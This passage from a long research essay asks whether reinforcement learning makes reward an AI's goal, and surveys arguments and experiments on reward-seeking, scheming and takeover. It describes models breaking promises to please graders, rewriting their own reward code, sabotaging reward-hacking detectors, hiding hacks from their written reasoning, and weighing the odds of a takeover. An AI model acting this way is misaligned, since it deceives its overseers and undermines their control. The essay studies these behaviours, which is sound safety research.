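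$$\frac{4^n}{1000},$$

which pass one to one at $n = 5$. A network that has learned to change over after five failures behaves as though it had done this sum. The training algorithm was model-free, but it produced a policy that acts on a model of the levers in order to collect what they pay. So the fact that engineers train a language model with policy gradients doesn't show that the result is a creature of habit.

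The profitable lever changed during this network's training, and the network sees each payment as it arrives, whereas engineers don't usually show a language model its score in the middle of an episode. With only two levers, an agent that wants the payment also behaves the same as one that wants to pull whichever lever is good, because pulling that lever is the only way to get the payment. The network would meet Turner's definition only if it were given a third lever that falsified the payment record and it chose that lever.

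Gwern and Turner have had much the same argument about AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible moves and uses a trained network to estimate who is winning. Gwern points out that with enough searching, errors in the estimates stop affecting the choice of move, and only wins and losses matter. Such Go programs will give up territory when they are ahead if that makes the win safer, although territory normally goes with winning. Turner agrees that a system that searched directly for reward would be optimising reward, but attributes much of AlphaZero's strength to its trained network, so the whole system may be pursuing something that went with reward in the past, such as winning. A game of Go probably can't settle this, because AlphaZero has no move that produces a win without a reward of 1, or that reward without a win.

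*Reward button alignment* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a case where an AI's goal can differ from its reward. Steven Byrnes, who expects powerful AI to use learning algorithms like the brain's, imagines an AI whose reward is connected to a physical button on a wall. The AI learns a model that predicts what will happen and a value function that estimates how good each situation is. When someone presses the button, the value function raises its estimate of the situation just before the reward, which is the sight of a person pressing the button. The AI's planner then looks for ways to make that happen again. Byrnes compares this to an addictive drug, and thinks a few presses would be enough. Someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and work out the buses to go back, without needing a thousand visits to learn how.

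Planning can also keep an agent away from reward, as in Turner's account of the robot that leaves the button alone. Byrnes agrees with Turner that a far-sighted agent with other goals may avoid whatever would replace them, and would change Turner's claim only from "won't" to "won't necessarily". The developers in *Reward button alignment* get their AI hooked on purpose, by first weakening or switching off any competing drives and then letting it watch the button. One commenter objected that human addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, and that a clever AI might likewise try to remove its craving. Byrnes replied that those addicts have many other drives, which the developers would have removed from the AI.

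Even then, the AI wants someone to press a button, which is not quite the same as wanting a number in a register. Byrnes isn't sure what it would do if it took over. It might force people to press the button, build a robot to press it, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself. That depends on how its value function generalizes to new situations, which is hard to predict for any trained system.

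Byrnes doesn't think today's language models learn in this way. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that they get most of their abilities from pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, and that reinforcement learning from human ratings mainly makes them more polite and relevant. If engineers push this training too hard, the model starts to repeat a word like "bean", which is odd but harmless. Byrnes worries more about training on tasks that a program can check, such as code with tests. Models trained this way have often lied and cheated, and more of it dilutes the good behaviour they picked up from human text.

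### A goal that fits all the evidence

Turner's robot and Byrnes's AI both learn what to value from whatever comes before reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that instead treats its rewards as data and tries to work out what they are for. If people send it a large reward because something about the world pleases them, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and "no observation can refute that".

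Suppose the coding model has two hypotheses about its goal, one that the fraction of tests passed is what counts and the other that the number in the register is. In ordinary training, eight passes out of ten put 0.8 in the register, so both hypotheses predict the same thing, and the odds between them stay the same however many episodes the model sees. Cohen and colleagues call this a fundamental ambiguity in the data about the agent's goal.

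The agent can resolve the ambiguity with an experiment. It fails the tests on purpose, writes 1.0 in the register, and sees which reward it gets. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to the register hypothesis. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per episode and there are 1,000 episodes left. If the register hypothesis is right, the agent gets 1.0 in the experiment and in every later episode. If it is wrong, the agent loses one episode's reward and goes back to honest work. The experiment is worth it when

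$$1000\,q + 799.2\,(1-q) > 800,$$

that is, when $q$ is above about 0.4%. And the result will favour the register, because a reward reaches the agent only by way of the signal. Suppose the engineers catch it and enter a zero as punishment. The register then reads zero, just as the register hypothesis predicts. The agent learns to hide the experiment from them, but it learns nothing against the hypothesis.

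The paper discusses several ways of avoiding the problem, including myopia (making the agent care only about the near future) and imitation learning (training it to copy people), and raises concerns about each. The calculation above shows why myopia might help. An agent with one episode left gets $q$ from the experiment and 0.8 from honest work, so it would have to be more than 80% sure of the register hypothesis before trying the experiment. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the paper concludes that, under two assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

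Turner would reply that the agent in this argument is already guided by reward, since it is looking for whatever determines its reward and intends to pursue that. The one-weight policy has no hypotheses about its goal, and the rubbish robot has hypotheses about rubbish. Turner makes the same point about AIXI, the idealised agent behind the delusion-box results. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but Turner knows of no real training method that approaches it in the limit. The argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents* seems right about agents that infer their goals from reward, but it gives little reason to think that training on rewards produces such agents.

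### Graders who make mistakes

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra tries to supply the missing reason. Cotra imagines a company called Magma that wants an AI, Alex, to do scientific research using an ordinary computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people using computers. Magma then trains it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. People judge much of its work and give it a positive reward when, for example, they believe it has answered a question truthfully.

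The evaluators will sometimes be wrong. Suppose they are wrong about five questions in every hundred and give one point for each answer they believe. Alex earns 95 points if it always gives the true answer and 100 if it always gives the answer they will believe. Each training update on those five questions makes Alex a little more likely to tell the evaluators what they want to hear. Wanting to convince the evaluators therefore earns Alex more reward than wanting to be truthful.

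Cotra expects Alex to understand its training very well, including the psychology of the people who judge it, and therefore to get the best scores by working out what they will reward. She calls this playing the training game. Joe Carlsmith, in his study of scheming AIs, argues similarly that an AI with this understanding can score best by aiming at reward. Cotra doesn't claim to know what Alex's underlying motive would be, since an AI with some other long-term goal would play the game too. She has put the chance that Alex would care about some version of reward at roughly 50%.

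Paul Christiano, one of the developers of training from human feedback, describes the same pressure as a sequence of steps. Alex does the task, people think it has done the task, it gets a high reward, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever it did. Any step can fail to lead to the next, and each such failure is a training example that distinguishes an AI that cares about an earlier step from one that cares about a later step. This answers Turner's red object example well. If reward and redness always occur together, training doesn't favor one over the other, but the goals that developers intend are almost never perfectly correlated with reward.

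Byrnes also argues that penalizing an AI for lying and stealing in practice penalizes it for getting caught, and that getting caught often wouldn't stop it from wanting to break rules. He compares the AI to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes. If a riot left the gates open and the guards gone, the prisoner would still leave, because the punishments only taught him which escapes fail. Byrnes expects an AI that writes scientific papers to end up wanting to impress the people who grade them.

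The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that training would teach an AI to want reward itself. Reward is an abstract goal. It doesn't appear in the text or video that a policy works from, and it usually arrives after the policy has made its decisions. Ngo notes that people care a great deal about pain and pleasure, which they feel, and hardly at all about the wiring between their brains' reward centres and everything else. An AI might eventually come to want reward, but Ngo guesses that this would take so long that the AI would already be superhuman and would have had other goals for some time.

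This order matters because an AI that already had a long-term goal when it came to understand reward could start seeking reward as a means to that goal, without changing what it ultimately wanted. Ngo thinks an AI could also come to want reward for its own sake in the current episode, but doubts that it would do so on a larger scale, because the concept of reward doesn't extend naturally beyond training. After deployment, an AI that wanted reward in general might try to get people to include its work in the next training run, perhaps by misbehaving just enough to make them correct it.

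Christiano answered that training would remove that habit. If the AI misbehaves to get into the training data, the misbehaviour then gets a low score. Training would leave an AI that acts as if the episode will count and tries to get a high reward. Christiano also thinks the comparison with genes is misleading. Our ancestors couldn't have aimed at spreading genes they had never heard of, but an AI will understand reward while it is still being trained. He was close to 50-50 on whether it would learn to aim at reward before it could replace human safety researchers.

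Ngo's timetable fits a robot that learns from scratch better than it fits a language model that has read textbooks on reinforcement learning. Turner's 2022 essay similarly argued that an agent would learn to care about other things before it knew what reward was. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner (2025) withdraws that argument, because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. The model may then think about reward from the first episode, and if those thoughts lead to high scores, the updates will strengthen them. According to Turner's own account of training, an agent comes to value reward in this way.

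### Different motives, the same score

Cotra's argument is strong against goals that would make the AI give up some reward, but much weaker as an argument that the AI would want reward in particular, because other goals lead to the same perfect score. This is the main lesson of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put forward in December 2025. In their model, a motive gains influence over an AI to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen it. A diagram shows how the AI's actions affect test results and graders' opinions, which determine the reward. The reward then determines which motives still have influence when the company deploys the AI, and that influence has further effects on the world.

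Suppose the coding model's reward is the fraction of tests passed plus a grader's mark between 0 and 1. One of the ten tests is faulty and expects a wrong answer, and the grader has a weakness for long comments. A model that wants only to write good code passes nine tests and gets 0.8 from the grader, for a total of 1.7. Three quite different models could get the full 2.0:

- A reward-seeker satisfies the faulty test and pads its comments because both raise its score.
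- A schemer that wants paperclips does the same so that training will leave its goal alone and people will deploy it.
- A model with a mixture of narrower drives has one drive to make tests pass, faulty or not, and another to write the sort of comments that graders like. It doesn't think about reward or the future.

The policy-gradient formula contains the return and the probability of the action. All three models take the same actions for the same return, so their scores can't determine which one training produces. That depends on what the model was like at the start and on which motives are easiest for the updates to build.

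A toy calculation shows how a motive's initial influence and its reward combine. Suppose each round of training multiplies a motive's influence by $1 + 0.01R$, where $R$ is the reward it earns, and pretraining on human text gives the wish to write good code 100 times as much influence as each of the other three motives. That wish earns less reward than the others, so its lead shrinks to about 23 to 1 after 500 rounds and disappears after roughly 1,560. After 2,000 rounds, each of the others has about 3.6 times as much influence. A motive that earns less can therefore remain the strongest if training stops early enough. The other three earn the same reward, so their influence relative to one another never changes.

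Mallen and Shlegeris discuss implicit priors that might decide whether training produces a reward-seeker, a schemer or a mixture of habits. Simplicity may help both reward-seekers and schemers, since one general aim can produce good behaviour everywhere and may take up less of the network than a separate drive for each situation. Counting favours schemers, because a vast number of long-term goals would all lead an AI to seek reward as a means. Speed favours reward-seekers over schemers, because a reward-seeker can skip the reasoning about why a high score will help with a long-term goal, though a mixture of habits may be quicker still.

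Training could even turn a schemer into a reward-seeker. If a schemer that wants paperclips does nothing in training except get reward, its desire for paperclips goes unused and may fade. This would be bad for the distant humans, who could no longer pay the AI in paperclips. But nobody has quantified the effects of simplicity or speed, and nobody knows how the considerations add up.

Whether a mixture of drives lasts also depends on how varied the training is. A mixture does badly on a new kind of task, because the AI may know what would score well but have no drive to do it. Each time this happens, the training update strengthens a more general drive. With thousands of kinds of task, a mixture looks unlikely to last. But if a company computes reward in only a handful of ways, one drive for each may be enough.

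Companies also consider more than reward when they choose which AI to deploy. A reward-seeker that reveals itself in an honest test is less likely to be deployed than a schemer that doesn't, so developers who can't recognise the schemer may end up selecting for the more dangerous kind of AI.

Some researchers think that an AI's motives depend heavily on the order of events in training, much as Turner describes. If an AI tries a trick early on and gets caught a few times, it may never try the trick again, even if a subtler version would have earned more reward. Mallen and Shlegeris find this somewhat plausible and concede that their diagram would then help little. The diagram also doesn't cover what an AI might decide about its goals on reflection.

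An AI could also come to want certain patterns of activity inside its own network, which training had tied to success as evolution tied happiness to food and company. Mallen and Shlegeris call this AI a wireheader and say it would choose to enter an experience machine. It doesn't want reward, but a distant civilisation couldn't change its network activity, just as it couldn't fill the AI's register. So premise 4 could be false as written even if the worry behind it is correct.

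### What reward hacking is evidence of

By 2025, language models were gaming their tests often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the models' goal after all. In a later essay, Turner argues that it was not, and attributes the confusion to the term "reward hacking". A widely cited 2016 definition of the term covers both unintended solutions and attempts to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Nearly everything people have observed is an unintended solution, such as writing out the expected answers to the tests, while Turner's original argument was only about whether models pursue the signal itself.

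A model's written reasoning doesn't settle whether reward is its goal either. A model that writes that some step will "get higher reward" may want reward for its own sake, but it may also be using the phrase loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way people write about AIs, or seeking reward as a means to something else. Turner concludes that researchers need better tests of a model's main motives.

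Several readers of the essay doubted that the difference matters. One suggested that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to what the reward measures than to what people intended, and that wanting this badly enough could be dangerous for much the same reasons as wanting reward. Another saw almost no practical difference except in the rare case where an AI can overwrite the number in memory. A third described a model that was told to make a function run faster and changed the timer to read zero. Byrnes would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like the camera with a picture stuck to its lens, although changing it looks like an attack on the signal.

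These readers may be right as far as designing safeguards goes, but the difference matters a lot to the distant humans. An AI that wants tasks solved may care about solved tasks in general, which someone in another universe could provide, or only about its own task, which they could not. If the AI wants the signal, all they can offer is a change to the register. Reward hacking is good evidence that training can produce motives nobody intended, but it is very little help in telling which of these motives the AI has.

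Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022. Language models know about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They have also read many stories in which clever AIs crave reward, and may imitate them. Developers can also easily give models priorities, so they could probably make a model value reward highly just by telling it to. Turner still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to turn a model into a reward optimiser without such help.

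### Where the predictions differ

Turner has said his view would be wrong if someone published evidence of an AI that, when it can either complete the task or get more reward, chooses the reward at least roughly 70% of the time across many kinds of task. The AI would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and its behaviour would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instructions or examples telling it to maximise reward. Cotra and Christiano would not be surprised by such an AI. Mallen and Shlegeris's model allows for it but doesn't require it, since a schemer or an AI with a mixture of drives could have earned the same scores.

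The two accounts also differ on what should happen when the grader changes but the weights don't. If engineers convince a reward-seeker that its new grader prefers short answers, it should immediately start giving them, even on tasks it has never seen and where a short answer is plainly worse. A model acting on habits learned in training should keep writing as before until enough further training has changed those habits.

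If Cotra and Christiano are right, the quality of the grading should affect how much a model cares about what graders think. Of two models trained on the same tasks, one whose graders are often fooled should care more than one whose graders are nearly always correct, because its training contains more cases in which telling the truth loses points. On Turner's account, the model's reasoning during training also matters. Two models could give identical answers and earn identical scores, but they should end up with different goals if one reasoned about the problem and the other reasoned about the grader.

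Ngo's view implies that an AI will first pick up other goals and seek reward as a means to them, and will want reward for its own sake only later, if ever. If researchers found that early versions of a model wanted reward for its own sake before they had any other lasting aim, that would be evidence against his view.

The arguments may differ most on how much depends on what a model has read. Suppose engineers remove everything about AI, reinforcement learning and reward from the text a model learns from, then train it as usual. The desire for reward should become much rarer if it comes mainly from concepts and stereotypes the model picked up by reading. If it comes mainly from graders' mistakes, the model should still develop it after seeing enough of their decisions to infer that it is being graded.

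## Whether training makes reward the goal: the experiments

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether a model changes its behaviour when it learns something new about its grader. They taught two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards, then compared what the copies did.

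### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest test would be to write into the prompt a grader's preference that conflicts with the user's, but capable models tend to notice that they are being tested. One model sided with the user because it reasoned that graders would reward that, so it didn't look like a reward-seeker even though it was seeking reward. GPT-5.5 also took the conflict for a test, and wrote its code in the user's preferred style.

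The researchers therefore put the belief into the model's weights, using a technique called synthetic document finetuning. For each claim, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as articles, memos and textbook passages, set in a world where the claim is true. The researchers then trained the model being tested on these documents, much as it first learned from ordinary text. Most of the claims concern trivial points of Python style, such as whether to use single or double quotes. In one invented transcript of a staff meeting, OpenAI's leadership treats double quotes as a matter of core values. The documents describe what people or graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might copy that AI.

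Teaching a model a single belief isn't enough to show what it wants. If a model learns that its grader likes single quotes and starts using them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Similarly, in early trials, researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and it then learned that EU law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

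So each copy learns two conflicting preferences. In copy A's documents the grader prefers single quotes and users prefer double quotes, and in copy B's it is the other way round. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the shares of programs in which each copy uses single quotes, the gap is

$$R_A - R_B.$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative one means it sides with users. Both copies have read equally about both kinds of quotes, so mere exposure can't produce a gap. Percentages are hard to compare when some are close to 0 or 100, so the paper often uses the difference in log-odds instead:

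$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_A}{1-R_A} - \ln\frac{R_B}{1-R_B}.$$

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think it had learned its role less thoroughly than the others, and the original model already favoured the grader. That explanation seems fair, but it also means the method can miss a motive that training only weakly instilled.

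### The o3 checkpoints

The main test used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a reinforcement learning run meant only to improve capabilities. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three points of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law, in both directions. They included EU law as a control, since a model writing code has little reason to care about it.

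The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, was larger at the late checkpoint than at the early one, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gap changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so it is unlikely that later checkpoints were just more impressionable. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less consistent on some longer ones.

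Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so the researchers also tried the method on honesty. In a task called Broken Promises Coding, the model gets the access it needs only if it promises a supervisor never to use a particular tool, and it can't finish the task without that tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. With about 300 attempts per condition, they broke the promise at these rates:

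| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing raised the odds of a broken promise about twofold at the early checkpoint and nearly 70-fold at the late one. A second task, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

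Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task. Most of the change came from the opposite belief. So the checkpoint already behaved as though only finishing the task counted, and its training may well have scored it that way.

These results are hard to explain if the late checkpoint acted only from narrow habits, but they fit Mallen and Shlegeris's reward-seeker and their schemer equally well.

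The results also don't show the kind of AI that would change Turner's mind, because breaking the promise both finishes the task and earns the reward, so the model never has to choose between them. In one transcript that comes a little closer, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues present this as an example, so we can't tell from it how often this happens.

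### After training on tests that can be cheated

Cotra and Christiano argue that graders' mistakes lead a model to care about graders. If they are right, models that have learned to cheat should show a larger gap. Redwood Research had separately trained two such models on coding tasks where cheating was rewarded, and lent them to the study.

The average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the figures were 2 and 15. The larger increase in gpt-oss-120b matches Redwood Research's impression that it had internalized its training more. The synthetic documents never mentioned the cheats that either model had learned, and those cheats have nothing to do with how a program builds a list, so the models had apparently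 learned something broader than a trick for passing tests.

That is evidence for Cotra and Christiano, but the comparison lacks a control, because the original models had no extra reinforcement learning. A better comparison would include a third model trained for just as long on the same problems, with tests it couldn't cheat. If its gap also rose to 86 points, practice at being graded would explain the rise, and the graders' mistakes would have contributed little.

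### How much the gap can show

The o3 checkpoints had not gone through the safety training that companies normally give a model before release. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training could teach a reward-seeker what graders look for in safety tests without changing what it wants. Their experiment doesn't test this, so its numbers can't be applied to released models.

The experiments also treat reward-seeking as specific to certain kinds of task. A model may think about graders when it writes code with tests but not in ordinary conversation. Even on coding tasks, some copies could state the new fact correctly when asked but didn't think of it while working. A small gap could therefore mean either that the model doesn't care about the grader or that it just didn't think of it.

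There is also only one o3 run, and a study of a different trait gives a reason to be careful about extending the trend. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) followed the open model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning and measured how often it showed behaviour such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. The rate was 25.0% before this training, 46.1% around step 200, and 11.8% at the end. Extending the trend from step 200 would have wrongly predicted a further rise. Reward-seeking may be different, because it earns reward almost everywhere, but one run can't establish that.

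The largest gap between the study and premise 4 is in what the study counts as reward-seeking. A "grader" here can be the program that scores training, an evaluator, or a monitor watching a model at work, and the model may want its approval only as a means. At least four AIs could have produced the 87% and the 9%:

- One wants a high number in its own register and expects the grader to put it there.
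- One wants approval from whoever is checking its work, whether or not a number results.
- One wants to do the task properly, and takes the grader's preferences as the best available evidence of what the task is.
- One wants paperclips and is keeping its graders happy so that nobody retrains it.

The distant humans could pay only some of these AIs. But the experiment changed only beliefs about what the grader prefers, and all of these AIs have a reason to respond to that.

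### Models that reached for the reward itself

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) describes an older experiment, in which researchers at Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways, beginning with flattery. The researchers then gave the models a task with access to the code that computed their own reward, which none of the earlier tasks had offered. The models changed that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts. A model with no training on the gameable tasks never did so in 100,000 attempts.

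This is the closest these experiments came to wireheading, and it happened about once in 700 attempts. An AI that wanted only a high number in its register, and understood what the code did, should have changed the code nearly every time unless it feared the consequences. A better explanation is that the models had learned a habit of taking shortcuts, which occasionally extended to a new one. The models were also much weaker than those of 2026, so the low rate is weak evidence about what a current model would do with the same access.

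*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model documents about ways of cheating on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals, reason about harmful goals, and fake good behaviour. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

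Training had not rewarded the model for most of this behaviour. If learning to cheat had turned it into a pure reward-seeker, it would have had no obvious reason to help a criminal. It seems instead to have come to see itself as a generally bad character, with the goals such characters have in its training text. An AI like that could want power, revenge or almost anything else, and some of those goals can be served from another universe.

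The researchers then changed one line of the instructions that the model saw during training, to tell it that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The two models earned nearly the same rewards for nearly the same actions but ended up with very different dispositions. This is good evidence that reward alone doesn't determine a model's goal, and it suggests that how a model interprets its own actions matters a great deal. It also casts doubt on any prediction of one particular goal from the fact that training uses reward, including the prediction in Premise 4.

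### What models write and what they leave out

Researchers could try to learn why a model follows its grader by reading its written reasoning, and sometimes this seems to work. For example, the late o3 checkpoint wrote that it wanted to complete the task because of how graders usually scored its responses, and then broke its promise.

But written reasoning leaves a lot out. On tasks that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model took that action without writing anything about graders. The models may have had other motives for some of those actions.

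Training can widen this difference. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

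The penalty changed the model's written reasoning much more than its behavior. A model may therefore still be pursuing reward even if its reasoning never mentions it, so searching transcripts may not be enough to rule out premise 4.

Researchers can also look inside the network. Højmark and colleagues recount that Anthropic, in its report on Claude Opus 4.8, describes using a monitor that reads the model's internal activity and finding signs that the model was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. These included some where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic interfered with the internal pattern that represents the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

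That is stronger evidence than a correlation, since it shows that Fable 5 was using its idea of the grader to earn reward. But interfering with the pattern can't show whether Fable 5 wanted the reward itself or something the reward would help it get. A student who studies an examiner's habits might likewise want the mark itself, a job, or to please a parent.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) provides some evidence against the view that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a pure reward-seeker. While reading transcripts, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model sometimes reasoned about how training on its present actions would shape later models, though nobody had prompted it to and the tasks didn't mention training. In some cases it considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely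 in future, and it took this into account in deciding what to do.

An AI that wants reward only on the current episode has no reason to think about how training will change it, because the update comes after the episode ends. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted it to have. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this habit grew out of elaborate reward-seeking earlier in training. If they are right, the order is almost the reverse of the one Ngo describes, in which an AI has other goals first and then learns to seek reward as a means to them. An AI that thought hard about the grader would start to think about training, and then about what it wanted training to leave unchanged. Premise 4 might then be true of a model for a while but false by the time the model was capable of a takeover.

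Occasional passages in one model's transcripts are weak evidence for that. Even if it were true, it wouldn't guarantee that the distant humans had anything to offer GLM-5.3. If the model cares about honest AIs in general, they can offer to build some, but if it cares how its own successors behave, they can't influence that any more than they can change a reward register.

### A test of whose reward counts

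None of these experiments tests whether a model would value reward that goes to someone else, let alone someone in another universe. Researchers could adapt Højmark and colleagues' method to test this, again by having the model choose between single and double quotation marks, since both give equally good code.

The first version would separate the register from the grader's verdict. One copy of the model learns that single quotes raise the number the training algorithm receives, while the grader's written verdict favours double quotes. The other copy learns the reverse. An AI that wants a high number in its register would use whichever quotes raise it, and one that wants approval would use whichever quotes the grader favours.

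In the second version, both copies learn that their own grader ignores quotation marks. They also learn that another laboratory keeps an exact duplicate of the model in a sealed building, and fills the duplicate's register whenever the original uses single quotes (for one copy) or double quotes (for the other). If the copies then differ in which quotes they use, that would suggest the model gives some weight to the duplicate's reward, since the choice has no effect on its own.

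A third version replaces the duplicate's reward with solved problems. The other laboratory solves a hundred extra coding tasks, which the model will never see, whenever the original uses the right quotes. The AIs from the earlier list should then differ as follows:

| What the model wants | Number or verdict | Duplicate's reward | Tasks solved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own register full | follows the number | no gap | no gap |
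| Every register of its design full | follows the number | gap | no gap |
| Its own grader's approval | follows the verdict | no gap | no gap |
| Tasks solved anywhere | no gap | no gap | gap |
| Paperclips, with reward as a means | follows the number | no gap | no gap |

The first and last rows, which matter most to the distant humans, are the same. Apollo's suggested test for instrumental reward-seeking could separate them, using another pair of copies that disagree about whether graders still have any power over the model's future.

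If a model ignored a duplicate in another branch, it might not care about the duplicate, or it might care but doubt that its choice could make any difference there. Putting the other laboratory in this universe, where it can read the model's output and respond to it, removes the second possibility.

Researchers could then put a price on the favour. Suppose the model values outcomes at $r + w r'$, where $r$ is its own reward, $r'$ is the duplicate's, and $w$ is the weight it gives to the duplicate. Helping raises $r'$ from 0 to 1 but now takes $c$ off its own reward. It helps when

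$$w > c,$$

so the highest price at which it still helps is an estimate of $w$. Next, the researchers move the duplicate into another branch, where people fill its register if they predict that the original will help. If the model thinks its choice changes the chance of this by $p$, it helps when $pw > c$. A model that helps at prices up to 0.4 in the first case and up to 0.02 in the second has a $w$ of 0.4 and a $p$ of 5%. It cares about the duplicate but is sceptical about the trade, and a larger payment might persuade it. A model with a $w$ of zero won't help at any price.

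The experiment could mislead if the model infers that its own grader shares the other laboratory's taste in quotation marks, as the earlier model did with EU law. As a control, the other laboratory could reward an unrelated model instead of the duplicate. If the gap stayed the same, concern for duplicates would not explain it. A reward-seeker might also suspect that its graders like generous models. To control for this, the researchers could teach some copies that graders reward generosity and others that graders punish it, then count only the part of the effect that appears in both groups.

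The experimenters would also need to show that the test can detect these goals, by training one model to value only its own reward and another to value the reward of every duplicate. Without that check, finding no gap could mean either that the model didn't care about the sealed building or that it never thought about it while writing code. Training a model to please users is difficult, which suggests that this step may be the hardest.

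Even a careful version of the test might show that a model has no stable answer. Its training never depended on what happened to a duplicate in a sealed building, so its choice could come from stories about copied minds in the text it had read. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would help separate the influence of that text from the effects of reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could be applied to concern for duplicates. If $w$ fell towards zero over a run while the model grew more sensitive to its own register, and if it kept wanting the number after it believed graders had lost their power, training would be producing the AI that premise 4 describes.

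## What each answer implies for sparing humans

If training produces an AI that wants only its own reward, and that AI is sure it isn't in a simulation and doesn't feel bound by any agreement made before its takeover, then humans in another universe have nothing to offer it. Whether it spares the people on Earth depends on how they could help it or affect its reward register.

### An AI that wants only its own reward

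While people still run the computers, they can give this AI the reward it values at almost no cost. Redwood Research proposes that developers do this deliberately, giving an AI whatever it wants that is cheap to provide, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. The proposal calls this satiation and compares the AI's wants to hunger, which isn't an especially moral motive but gives people no need to steal when they can get food honestly.

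The main example reworks Cotra's story about Alex, an AI that learns to tell its evaluators what they want to hear. Suppose the developers find that Alex wouldn't trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. Alex wants the training algorithm to compute an update from that 1, but doesn't care whether anybody uses the updated model. So at the end of each task, the developers compute the update from a reward of 1 but keep using the old model. They also add a small bonus for good work so that Alex still has a reason to try.

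Let $s$ be the value of this payment as a share of the best outcome Alex could hope for, which is 0.99 here. Let $f$ be the probability, by Alex's estimate, that the developers will keep paying, and $t$ the probability that a takeover would succeed. If a failed takeover earns nothing, Alex attempts one only when

$$t > f s.$$

With $f$ at 95%, Alex would have to be 94% sure of winning. If the developers gave no extra reward and honest work earned 0.6 on average, a 60% chance would be enough.

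The developers have to know what the AI wants before they can make the offer. Redwood Research suggests finding out by giving the AI real choices between a sure payment and a gamble on something better, but an AI may not admit to wanting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having hidden preferences when it faced such a choice. In one trial it picked a \$50 donation to charity, with \$5 more for doing the task well, and the experimenter made the donation. As with honest tests, an AI may also doubt that the offer is real.

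A register AI that knows where it is has an advantage as a partner in a local deal, because nobody in another universe can bribe it to turn against its developers. Redwood Research counts motives that distant parties can influence as hard to satisfy, because developers have little control over what happens far away.

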